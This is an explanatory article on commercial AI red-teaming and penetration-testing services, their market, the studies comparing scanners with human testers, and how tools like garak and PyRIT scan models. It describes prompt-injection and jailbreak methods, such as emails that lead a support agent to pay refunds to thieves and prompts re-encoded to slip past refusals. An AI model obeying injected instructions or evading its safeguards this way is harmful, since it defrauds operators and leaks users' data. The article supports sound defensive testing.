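# Adversary Emulation and Checklist Scanning in Commercial AI Red-Team Services

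## The services on sale and what their names mean

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a hostile or careless user could make it do. Security companies sell it as a service, alongside a similar one called an AI penetration test, or "AI pentest". Services sold under either name range from cheap ones, in which a program sends stock prompts to a chatbot overnight, to expensive ones, in which a team spends weeks imitating one particular kind of criminal.

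According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in wargames, red being the colour of the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the term for teams that break into a company's systems to rehearse a theft or an act of sabotage, and AI developers later borrowed it from computer security. The term still has no single agreed meaning. X-Force Red, IBM's team of professional hackers, doubted that the industry would agree on common testing terms any time soon, so it explained how its own members used them.

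### The system under attack

A language model takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. In a chatbot, the operator writes standing instructions (the system prompt), the user types a message, and the model receives both and writes a reply. With document retrieval, ordinary search software first looks through a collection of files for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from, say, a returns policy that was never in its training data.

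In tool calling, the operator gives the model a list of functions, each with a short description, such as "look up an order by number". When the model's output contains a request in the right format, the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, usually in a loop where it reads its input, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the job is finished. An agent can therefore take mistaken actions, some of which cost money.

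A fictional retailer uses an AI agent to handle its support inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, searches the company's internal documents, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. This design is ordinary enough that CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a very similar one in a guide to red-teaming tools. In CSET's example, a company assistant can read and send email and access private data, and outside attackers hide instructions for it so that it sends them the data.

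Nearly every seller's description includes two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for abusive text as dialogue for a play. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working. The support agent has no chat window, so injections reach it indirectly, in the body of an email or in a document someone has planted in the files it searches.

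Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but they need separate names because an injection can cause harm without producing any forbidden text. For example, the support agent's job includes paying out $150. If an injected email causes it to pay $150 to the wrong person, a test that looks only for forbidden text will miss the attack.

Web developers have a clean defence against older attacks of this sort, but language models have no equivalent. Respan, a software vendor, explains the difference in a summary of work by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. A database handles commands and values separately, so a developer can ensure that a customer's input is treated only as a value. A model receives the system prompt, the email, the retrieved documents and the tool results as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in that stream enforces which parts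 are instructions.

### Four kinds of test

A vulnerability scan is an automated check of a system against a list of known weaknesses or stock attacks. In *Getting the best value out of security assessments* (2019), a buyer's guide to the pre-AI versions of these services, the security tester Bojan Zdrnja says scanners find easy problems such as missing patches, default accounts and bad settings. The output is a list, sometimes with false alarms in it. Scans miss flaws that take an understanding of the business to find. Zdrnja's example is an online bank that accepts a transfer of minus 100 euros, which moves money to the person who was supposed to pay. In an earlier version of the guide, *Getting (proper) value out of security assessments* (2019), he joked that scanners always missed such flaws because none of them had AI yet. Vendors now sell scanners that do.

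A scan of the support agent would send it a library of known jailbreaks and prompt injections and log the replies. If the agent refunded the same order twice when a customer wrote from two addresses, the scan would probably miss it.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit as many weaknesses as possible within an agreed scope. According to Zdrnja, it usually takes 5 to 15 working days. Because time is short, the client is meant to remove obstacles, for example by providing a version of a mobile app whose code has not been scrambled. The retailer would hand over test accounts, the system prompt and a list of the agent's tools. The testers would then work through the inbox, the document store, the order lookup, the refund function and the underlying web server. They deliver a report of verified findings with advice on fixing each one. The report covers only the agreed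 scope and usually contains little about whether the company's staff would have noticed a real attack.

A red-team exercise starts from a goal. The retailer might ask the attackers to extract $5,000 in refunds on orders that never existed, without the fraud desk noticing. With a $200 cap, that takes at least 25 refunds, so the attackers need concealment as well as persuasion. They may use almost any means, including new exploits and deceiving staff. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The client gets an account of how the attackers reached the goal, or failed to, and usually of how well the defenders did. Penetrify's *What is Red Team?*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives the length as weeks to months, with minimal notice to the defenders.

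This realism reduces coverage. Penetration testers who find one way to steal refunds keep looking for others, while a red team may simply use the first one it finds. Zdrnja warns that such a team can miss other vulnerabilities, so a red-team exercise is the wrong service for a buyer who wants a list of flaws to fix.

Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise that copies the goals, resources and methods of a specified attacker. Ridge Security, another vendor, defines it as using threat intelligence, which is collected evidence about how attackers operate, to duplicate a real threat actor's behaviour. For the retailer, the attacker might be a refund-fraud ring that buys leaked order numbers and works only by email. The testers would limit themselves to the same means, even if they spotted an easier way in through the warehouse software. They would learn a good deal about the threat from that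 ring and much less about the threat from, for instance, a disgruntled employee who can edit the internal documents. An emulation based on threat intelligence and run on live systems, often with a regulator overseeing it, is called a threat-led penetration test, although it is closer to a red-team exercise.

All of these services rely on a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what they could harm. In CSET's bank vault example, a bank that fears cat burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope. A bank that fears smooth talkers gives its team personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only make a smooth talker look suspicious. CSET argues that an automated tool has a threat model too, because its makers built one in when they chose which attacks it sends. Human testers also need rules of engagement, the written agreement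 on scope, permitted actions, stop conditions and reporting. For the support agent, that agreement should first settle whether testers may move real money.

None of these tests is simply a better version of another. Zdrnja recommends starting with a scan, then doing a penetration test, then a red-team exercise. He calls it a waste of money to hire attackers who will take over the network's main administrator account within 30 minutes.

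### Labels with two meanings

"AI pentest" can mean a penetration test *of* an AI system or one carried out *by* AI. Snyk, a code-security company, sells the first kind. Its consultants draw up a threat model with the client, then assess the AI model's behaviour and the surrounding APIs (interfaces that programs use to call one another), integrations, data privacy and infrastructure. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, put the second kind on general sale on 31 March 2026. Its AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a customer's applications, which may contain no AI, and confirm them with multi-step attacks. A retailer that bought this service by mistake might learn a lot about its login page but nothing about how its AI support agent handles a deceptive email. "AI-run penetration test" is the clearer name for the second kind.

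Sometimes both meanings apply at once. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, recounts how an autonomous AI agent took over McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours in February 2026, exposing 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts. Both the attacker and the target were AI systems, but the agent got in through SQL injection, a decades-old web flaw in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Testers could have sent the chatbot any number of clever prompts without finding that flaw.

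"AI red teaming" is harder to define. In the narrow sense, it means probing a model for harmful output. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who provoke a model into hateful, pornographic or biased replies before the public does, sometimes by imitating users who mean no harm. In the broad sense, it means attacking a whole system, including its tools, data and permissions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, treats the two as separate steps in its red-teaming guide, with one for individual prompts and a later one for the entire system.

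Official definitions do not settle the matter. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, and adds that testers often work in a controlled setting with the developers. This definition omits the adversary, the mission and the real-world conditions found in NIST's older definition of a red-team exercise. An overnight run of stock prompts arguably meets the AI definition but plainly fails the older one. A company can therefore call its chatbot red-teamed in good faith when nobody has attempted anything that a security professional would recognise as a red-team exercise. OWASP's April 2026 market overview, *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*, uses the term more broadly still. It counts mitigating and governing risks as part of red teaming, which would include much of a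 security department's work.

Sellers distinguish pentests from AI red teaming in conflicting ways. HiltLock, a small vendor of automated tests, tells customers that a pentest looks for flaws in code and AI red teaming looks for flaws in behaviour. HackerOne connects businesses with freelance hackers, and its product guide, *AI Systems Testing*, lists prompt injection among the things its pentest of AI features finds, even though prompt injection is a flaw in behaviour.

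### What is on the market

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes a market that ranges from consulting to automated platforms, in which many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor tests realistic behaviour or replays a packaged set of jailbreaks. The article covers OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which separates simple systems, such as chatbots with document retrieval, from advanced ones that call tools. The support agent is an advanced system, so a jailbreak-only service would leave most of it untested.

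Automated platforms are the cheapest option. CSET examined 18 tools that run tests directly against a model and found that most send predetermined prompts through a predetermined process. A judge, which can be a rule, a model or a person, then decides whether each attempt succeeded, and many tools report the share of successes as an attack success rate. HiltLock's product has 27 families of attack and uses what it finds in one round to plan the next, which puts it between a scan and an AI-run penetration test. No human takes part unless the customer pays extra. HiltLock also promises to carry out no destructive tool actions. This is a sensible precaution, but if a refund counts as destructive, the run will stop before issuing one, and the retailer won't learn what it most wants to know.

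AI-run penetration tests cost more than a basic scan and far less than tests done by people. AWS bills by the task-hour, which is one hour of work by one task. Several tasks run in parallel, so a four-hour test of an online shop can use 24 task-hours. Aikido charges a flat fee for an attack by 250 agents, which it claims is as thorough as a two-week manual test, and waives the fee if the agents find nothing. Prices for these services go out of date quickly. XBOW, a prominent maker of AI testing agents, withdrew its on-demand Lightspeed test on 16 July 2026 and now refers buyers to its sales team.

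The most convenient figures for human penetration tests come from a press release by XBOW, an interested party. XBOW puts the traditional service at $10,000 to $35,000 or more and 35 to 100 days. It counts from scheduling to final report, whereas Zdrnja's much shorter figure of 5 to 15 working days covers only the testing. Hiring human testers does not guarantee that the work will go beyond a checklist, either. HackerOne describes its standalone pentest of AI systems as "checklist-driven", which suits a customer who needs a document for an auditor.

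Consultants and specialist firms also test a single system in depth. The security firm DeepKeep, for example, red-teamed an agent that Milliman had built in-house and found that the agent's guardrail failed.

Crowdsourced testing pays outsiders for results. A bug bounty has no end date and is open to anyone in HackerOne's community of more than two million. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes a narrower service, in which staff hold a threat-modelling workshop with the client and then recruit researchers to pursue the agreed objectives. The service covers both senses of AI red teaming under one contract. A researcher who used an assistant to change another customer's password would earn thousands of dollars for a critical finding, while one whose prompt produced a picture with blood in it might earn a fixed $250.

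| Service | Who does the work | Time | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-team run (HiltLock) | Software | 12–24 hours for all attack families | $500 a run |
| AI-run penetration test (AWS) | AI agents | 4 hours in the online-shop example | $50 a task-hour; $1,200 in that example |
| AI-run penetration test (Aikido) | AI agents | – | $4,000 |
| Traditional penetration test (XBOW's estimate) | Human testers | 35–100 days, scheduling to report | $10,000–$35,000 or more |
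| Penetration test of an AI system (HackerOne) | 1–5 testers | 2 weeks | – |
| Crowdsourced red teaming (HackerOne) | Tens to hundreds of researchers | 15 or 30 days, plus about a week before and a week after | Suggested minimum bounties from $200–$500 (low severity) to $3,000–$5,000 (critical) |

AI laboratories, the companies that train the models, use a different sort of help. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the work of policing online platforms. Anthropic had earlier asked several hundred crowdworkers to make its model behave badly. Gillespie and colleagues, who describe both efforts, add that laboratories often reward outside experts with access credits, job prospects or prestige instead of money, which may be why this work has no price list. These experts examine a model before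 anyone has connected it to an inbox or a refund button. If the retailer hears that the model inside its support agent has passed expert red teaming, it still knows very little about the agent as a whole.

Larger companies are now buying the testing firms. On 2 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced agreements to acquire Dreadnode, whose platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, and Fiddler, which monitors agents at work. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites reported prices of $95 million and $400 million. In August, the network-security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026), and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*,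 2026).

OpenAI's purchase probably has the oddest consequences. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its testing tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents (OpenAI, 2026). It said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted the tools. If the retailer built its support agent on Frontier and relied on the built-in tests, OpenAI's software would be checking an agent that runs on OpenAI's platform. The tests would be convenient and may well catch problems early, but the retailer could hardly present the results as an independent assessment.

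## How scans came to be sold as penetration tests

The argument over what counts as a real test is older than AI red teaming. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010) reported that vendors were marketing web vulnerability scanners as "point-and-click pentesting" tools that needed little or no human help. Human testers complained then, and still do, that some firms run a scanner, put their own logo on the output and bill the client for a penetration test. These firms get away with it because many clients can't tell the difference and some don't care.

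### Why cheap tests can drive out good ones

George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out economists' standard account of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. A lemon is a car that turns out to be bad. The seller knows what the car is like and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car is worse, and buyers offer less.

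Suppose four firms each sell something called a penetration test. A buyer who could see inside the tests would value them at $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The last is a scan with a cover page. Each test costs 80% of its value to carry out, so the costs are $32,000, $24,000, $16,000 and $8,000. Buyers can't tell the tests apart, so they offer the average value, $25,000. The best firm would lose $7,000 a job at that price, so it leaves the market. The remaining tests are worth $20,000 on average, which is less than the second firm's $24,000 cost, so that firm leaves too. The average drops to $15,000, and the firm with costs of $16,000 also leaves. Only the scan remains, at $10,000. Each firm that left could have sold its test at a price that benefited both it and the buyer, if the buyer had been able to recognise the better test.

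The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, applied the argument to security products. His example was Secustick, a USB stick whose maker claimed that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net took one apart and found no self-destruct feature, a password check that anyone could bypass, and unencrypted data. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick on his own desk was any better. A secure product costs more to make, reaches the shops later and often does less, so it tends to lose to an insecure one that makes the same claims. He recalled that more than a hundred firewalls competed around 1990, and that the winners were those that were easy to set up.

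Schneier's remedy was a signal, meaning something buyers can see that good sellers can offer more easily than bad ones. Warranties, independent inspections, technical standards and reputation can all be signals, but he thought most signals in security were mediocre. Reviewers of intrusion-detection systems, for instance, compared the number of attack signatures in each product because they could count them. The 27 attack families and 250 agents that sellers of AI tests now advertise are similar figures. Aikido's promise to waive its fee if its agents find nothing looks more like a warranty, but a buyer most needs compensation when a test misses something serious, and a single trivial finding might be enough to earn the fee.

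John Neystadt, a reader of Schneier's essay, doubted that the used-car story fits software, because a man selling his car deals with each buyer once, whereas a software company needs customers to come back and will suffer for selling them bad products. His argument holds if customers eventually find out that what they bought was bad. Buyers of penetration tests often don't, because a flaw that the tester missed may go unexploited for years.

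Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes a more serious objection, that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. On this view the product is a silver bullet, meaning one that neither side knows how to evaluate. An essay called *The Market for Silver Bullets* develops the idea. Akerlof's account still seems right for a relabelled scan, since the firm knows it only ran an automated tool. The silver-bullet account fits honest work better, because a careful tester who finds nothing doesn't know whether the system is sound or whether a colleague would have broken in.

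In a paper quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore sort many security problems into hidden information and hidden action. A client who hires penetration testers faces both, because the client knows neither how skilled the testers are nor how hard they worked. An exam can reveal something about their skill but very little about their effort on a particular job.

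### Certificates, and who pays for them

Akerlof's buyers would pay for quality if they could see it. A buyer who only needs a certificate might not, even with perfect information.

Card payments created many such buyers. Businesses that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which Doupé and colleagues call the most prominent of several standards that had made web scanning a requirement. Bau, in the Stanford slides *State of the Art*, more cautiously describes automated testing as an accepted way to comply. Under the rules of the time, a business could meet one requirement for its public websites with a manual or automated assessment, or by installing a firewall, but a separate rule required a penetration test every year. A shop owner in a hurry could easily conclude that one scanner report satisfied both.

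The certification of American health record systems is a better-documented case of a certificate that had little to do with attackers. A 2009 law paid healthcare providers to adopt certified electronic record systems. Austin's 2011 master's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, examined the criteria of CCHIT, a leading certifier. Of its 286 criteria, 46 concerned security. These came with 60 test scripts and another 52 "self-attestation" scripts, for which developers supplied documents. One criterion required case-sensitive passwords, but none tested for ordinary coding errors. Austin and his colleagues exploited a range of such errors in two record systems, one open-source and one commercial. Neither system was certified at the time, though the open-source one later was. Austin proposed adding tests written from an attacker's side, such as a patient trying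 to edit another patient's details.

The company under test usually chooses and pays the penetration tester, while its customers, bank or auditor rely on the report. Geer (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a mailing-list post, passed on a story he called hearsay about eBay car buyers who paid a mechanic near the seller to inspect the car before they bought it. That arrangement makes sense because the person who would be stuck with a bad car chooses and pays the mechanic. By contrast, if our retailer needs a clean report on its support agent by Friday to close a deal, it has an incentive to avoid a thorough tester, and being better informed would not remove that incentive.

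### Scanners against people

Academic researchers have compared scanners with human testers several times, and their results support only part of the testers' complaint.

Doupé and colleagues built WackoPicko, a working photo-sharing website with 16 deliberate flaws, and ran 11 scanners against it, eight commercial and three open-source. They tested each scanner first with only the home page address, then with a login as well, and finally with a record of a person's visits to the vulnerable pages. Every scanner missed the same eight flaws in all three modes, while a group of students with average security skills found 15.

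Some of the misses came from poor crawling. For example, the scanners failed to upload a picture, so they never reached the flaw in the upload feature. Finding other flaws required some understanding of what the site was for. A customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing, and no scanner detected this. A support agent that refunds one order twice makes the same kind of mistake. One scanner logged in as administrator with the username "admin" and the password "admin" but didn't report the weak login, apparently because it didn't detect that the login had succeeded.

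Buyers could learn almost nothing about a scanner's quality from its price, as one would expect from the lemons argument. The researchers scored each scanner by how hard the flaws it found were to reach and detect. Burp cost about $190 and scored 13, the same as Webinspect, which cost $6,000 to $30,000. AppScan cost at least $17,550 and scored 10, one point more than a free tool. Acunetix had the top score, 14, and had found six of the 16 flaws. It later advertised its first place in the study on its website.

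The researchers acknowledged that the scores were subjective, and one purpose-built website can't represent all others. They didn't report how many students took part or how long they spent. The experiment shows that ordinary people could find flaws that the scanners of 2010 missed, but it doesn't show what hiring them would have cost.

*One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), by Austin and his supervisor Laurie Williams, compared four methods of finding flaws in two real health-record systems, Tolven and OpenEMR, and measured the time each took. Austin's thesis sets out the study in full. A scanner attacked the running site, a second tool read the source code, people followed a written plan of 137 tests, and people explored freely. The scanner found by far the most flaws per hour. On Tolven, people exploring freely found nothing in 15 hours, while the scanner found 22 real flaws that took an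 hour to check. A 2013 follow-up by Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third record system and again ranked the scanner fastest.

A later study reversed that ranking. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, a medical-records system of almost four million lines of code, using two scanners and two code-reading tools. People exploring freely found 185 flaws, compared with 23 for the scanners, and worked about four times as fast.

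| Method | Tolven (Austin) | OpenEMR (Austin) | OpenMRS (Elder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner attacking the running site | 22 (22 an hour) | 710 (71 an hour) | 23 (0.55 an hour) |
| Tool reading the source code | 50 (2.8 an hour) | 1,321 (33 an hour) | 823 (1.2 an hour) |
| People following a written plan | 37 (0.55 an hour) | 63 (0.94 an hour) | 37 (0.69 an hour) |
| People exploring freely | 0 | 12 (0.40 an hour) | 185 (2.2 an hour) |

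Much of the reversal probably comes from how flaws were counted. A scanner may raise dozens of alerts about a single mistake in the code. Elder and colleagues merged such duplicates, which turned 787 correct scanner alerts into 23 flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. Austin seems to have counted each correct alert separately. At 34 to one, his 710 flaws in OpenEMR would shrink to about 21, or two an hour, which is still faster than his human testers but by a much smaller margin. His hours for the scanner also cover only the time people spent checking its output. *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Metro, 2020), a thesis by one of Elder's co-authors, had still ranked the scanner first on flaws per hour, so anyone who quotes a single such figure in a sales pitch deserves some suspicion.

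The human total needs a caveat too, because Elder and colleagues drew the 185 flaws from 484 reports by students on a large university course, and no commercial client gets that many testers. Still, the researchers rated 165 of the students' 185 flaws as more severe, compared with 142 of the 823 that the code-reading tools found.

The studies agree much more closely on how little the methods' findings overlapped. In OpenMRS, only one flaw turned up with all four methods. Of the 23 flaws the scanners found, 13 were found by no other method, so a company that replaced its scanner with people would have missed them.

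There is a good case for scanning, as long as the seller calls it that. Most of the scanners in the WackoPicko experiment finished within half an hour. A scanner can repeat the same checks after every change to the software, which a two-week penetration test can't. If someone at the retailer edits the support agent's instructions, a scan that night may catch a mistake before any customer does. Zdrnja thinks every organisation should scan regularly, preferably with its own tools. In Austin's study the scanner found 214 instances of SQL injection in OpenEMR, and paying people by the day to find them one at a time would be wasteful.

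Zdrnja also earns his living as a penetration tester, as do many of the loudest critics of scanning. They gain when buyers believe that only people can do the job properly, just as Acunetix gains from being ranked first. That is a reason to give more weight to the university studies, whose authors had no tests to sell. Those studies support Zdrnja's claim that scanners miss flaws in business logic, but not the idea that a human tester makes a scanner unnecessary.

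### Early remedies

The industry tried to fix the market in several ways, mostly by supplying the signals that Schneier had found so weak.

Testing methodologies came first. The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual appeared in 2001, and OWASP and NIST later published their own guides. These documents list the stages of a test and the things to check, so a client can at least ask which ones the tester covered. Other schemes vetted the testers. Under the UK's CHECK scheme, a government security agency approves companies to test public-sector systems, and team leaders had to pass a practical exam. CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, accredits companies and examines individual testers, and has had an AI module since 2026.

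In 2015 the payment card industry's standards council published guidance to clear up confusion between the terms "scan" and "penetration test". It compared the two services and described a penetration test as a manual process that might use some tools, so a scanner report alone would not qualify.

The evidence that any of this worked is patchy. There is some for methodologies, because two of the studies above included people who followed a written plan. In OpenEMR, the planned tests found everything that free exploration had found and much more. In OpenMRS, where Elder and colleagues based the plan on an OWASP standard, planned testing was the only method that found flaws in all nine categories of weakness the study covered, but it found 37 flaws, a fifth as many as free exploration. A written plan seems to work well at keeping testers from forgetting whole areas, but it doesn't seem to replace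 a tester's own ideas.

The case for accreditation rests largely on plausibility, since none of these studies compared accredited testers with unaccredited ones. An exam should keep out people who can only run a scanner, which is useful, but a certified tester can still run a scanner and stop there. HackerOne's "checklist-driven" pentest of AI systems suggests that clearer definitions did not get rid of customers who mainly want a document, either.

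### "Security theater" in AI

The old dispute carried over when AI developers took up red teaming. The best-known version of the complaint appears in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024). Security theater is a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six published exercises, classified 104 research papers, and read the comments that companies and others had sent to NIST about red teaming.

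The six exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All were called red teaming, but they had little else in common. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while red teaming in two of the exercises reportedly lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of attack worked easily instead of trying harder ones. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and nobody published the full cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

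That last fact is less bad than it sounds, because the developers may have fixed what the testers found, and a problem doesn't always justify cancelling a product. But Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether problems had been fixed, because the reports left this out. They also noted that an internal team may never recommend holding back its employer's product, while an outside team may recommend it but be unable to enforce it. This is the same problem as when a tested firm pays its tester, except that here the firm also writes the public summary.

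The research papers were just as varied. In 42 of the 104, researchers used AI to help generate or judge attacks, in 20 they worked manually, and in the rest they used automated search or attacked a particular part of a model. Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with output whose harm people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that nobody defends, such as leaked private data. The retailer's main worry, a refund paid to a thief, is an undisputed harm, so a lot of the work called "red teaming" would be of little use to the retailer.

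Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" was narrower than critics who quote it tend to suggest. They aimed it at people who present red teaming, as publicly defined, as an answer to every possible risk. They thought red teaming was valuable, and in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They worried about companies using it as a sort of rubber stamp, announcing that they had done red teaming but giving no details. They worked from public documents and acknowledged that companies may do better work in private. They also studied AI developers testing models, mostly their own, rather than firms selling tests to clients such as retailers, so their findings apply to the commercial market only by analogy.

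They ended with a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The main ones are these:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the system will the team test, and with which safeguards in place? What is the threat model? Which vulnerability is the team looking for, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable? What would count as success, and could someone else reproduce the exercise? |
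| During | Who is on the team, what expertise do they have, and what do they gain by taking part? Do their time, computing power and access resemble a real attacker's? What instructions, methods and automated tools do they use? |
| After | Who gets to see the report, and what does it leave out? What did the exercise cost? Did it succeed by the standard set beforehand? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone check the fixes? |

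A firm selling a relabelled scan would struggle with several of these questions. If it has bought a library of stock prompts, it won't have a good answer when the retailer asks why the test concentrates on abusive language, or whether the testers' access resembles that of a refund thief who can only send email. The questions on success and acceptable risk are harder for the retailer, which must decide before the test whether one fraudulent refund in a thousand attempts is a failure. Feffer and colleagues presented the list as a starting point and left others to work out how to grade the answers.

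The 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues began from a US presidential order that mentioned red teaming eight times without explaining how to do it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) report in *Security practices in AI development* that the government rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The order's definition of red teaming remains almost word for word in NIST's glossary, including the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticized.

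Spelda and Stritecky still found no well-defined practice behind the name. They also argue that the public came to accept developers' safety claims because of the visible routine of training, attacking and retraining a model, rather than because the methods could support the claims. They reason partly from ordinary software, where even a simple program has too many possible paths to test them all. Every test result is therefore a prediction from a sample, and they think the same holds for language models. This is a sound objection to a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one to a report of what a team tried and what happened, which is all that a good penetration tester ever offered.

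Buyers also have more help than they did, including OWASP's criteria for judging vendors. And the tools have improved at a task where people used to have the advantage. The scanners of 2010 couldn't determine what a coupon was for, whereas an AI agent can work it out by reading the page, so AI-run tests don't clearly belong with either the scans or the human-run tests of the old comparison.

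## Running an automated scan of an AI system

A scan of an AI system sends it a large set of prepared attacks, judges each reply and adds up the results. Much of the software is free. garak, a command-line tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, works a little like Nmap, which sends packets to a computer network and analyzes the responses. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists the current release as 0.18.0, with more than 190 probes for different kinds of failure. PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI red team. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, release 1.2.1 combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for human testers, and components programmers can use to build their own attacks.

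Some paid products build on the free ones. Microsoft (2025) put PyRIT inside the AI Red Teaming Agent, a feature of its commercial Foundry platform. Giskard, which also publishes an open-source scanner, sells a platform called Giskard Hub. According to Giskard's *Release Notes*, version 3.1.0, released on 3 November 2026, added an "autonomous agent audit", in which AI agents explore the customer's agent, work out the risks of its use, and run attacks aimed at those risks. This audit is closer to an AI-run penetration test than to a scan, so a buyer needs to know which features the provider used.

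### From attack categories to a report

The tester begins by choosing what to look for. By default, garak runs every probe its makers have left enabled. PyRIT groups its tests into scenarios, and Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists built-in ones for harmful content, jailbreaks, data leaks, scams and several other risks. These defaults suit a general-purpose chatbot. The retailer cares much more about refunds and customers' addresses than about whether its support agent can be made to write malware. The OWASP AI Exchange guide *AI security testing* suggests removing attacks whose success the owner would accept, but saving them in case the owner's view changes.

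Next, the software needs prompts. It can load stored ones or have a second language model, the attacker model, write new ones for a stated goal. Stored prompts are cheap and make two scans easy to compare, but they aren't tailored to the target. OWASP AI Exchange recommends tailoring prompts for anything beyond a standard chatbot. A car dealer, for example, should check whether customers can get its chatbot to quote prices. For the retailer, a tailored prompt might ask for a refund on an order outside the returns period.

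The scanner can then paraphrase, translate or encode each prompt. A model that refuses a request in ordinary English may comply with the same request in another form, because safety training covers some forms better than others. These changes also make a scan look bigger. A provider that starts with 520 prompts, adds four altered versions of each and collects five replies to every version can truthfully advertise 13,000 tests, even though they are all based on the same 520 ideas.

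The scanner sends the prompts to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete application. garak can connect to either. PyRIT can reach an application through the application's programming interface or by operating its web page in a browser. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects five replies per prompt by default. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system, and to send attacks through the system's normal entry point so that the system's filters apply.

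A judge then scores each reply. The simplest judges search for particular words. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the tool, describes one that looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". Other judges are small models trained to recognise, say, toxic language, or large language models that read the reply alongside a set of instructions. garak also has a judge for invented software packages, which looks up each package the model recommends in a public repository. This kind of judge is especially useful because it checks a fact outside the conversation. The equivalent for the support agent would be to check the payment records for a refund.

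For each test, garak reports how many replies seemed acceptable out of the total, for example 840 out of 840, and marks the test as failed if even one reply was bad. The attack success rate depends on whether the provider counts replies or prompts. Suppose a scan sends 100 prompts and collects five replies to each, and 20 of the prompts succeed once. The rate is 4% if the provider counts replies and 20% if it counts prompts. Both are correct, so the provider has to state in the report which one it used.

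Finally, the software groups the results by the categories in a published list, usually OWASP's Top 10 risks for applications that use language models. garak labels its probes for this purpose. Derczynski and colleagues showed that grouping the same results by a different list changes the summary at the top of the report, and they advised users to choose a list that fits the system.

### How often judges are wrong

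*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure judges' mistakes. The researchers, all at Fujitsu, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard's open-source scanner and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. They read more than a thousand replies themselves and compared their verdicts with the scanners'. All four scanners made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong about 37% of the time in detecting successful attacks.

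One keyword judge treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. Language-model judges did better overall, but their errors were stranger. One identified harmful information in a reply but still passed it because another part of the reply was a refusal. Another invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, then failed a valid refusal for not meeting it.

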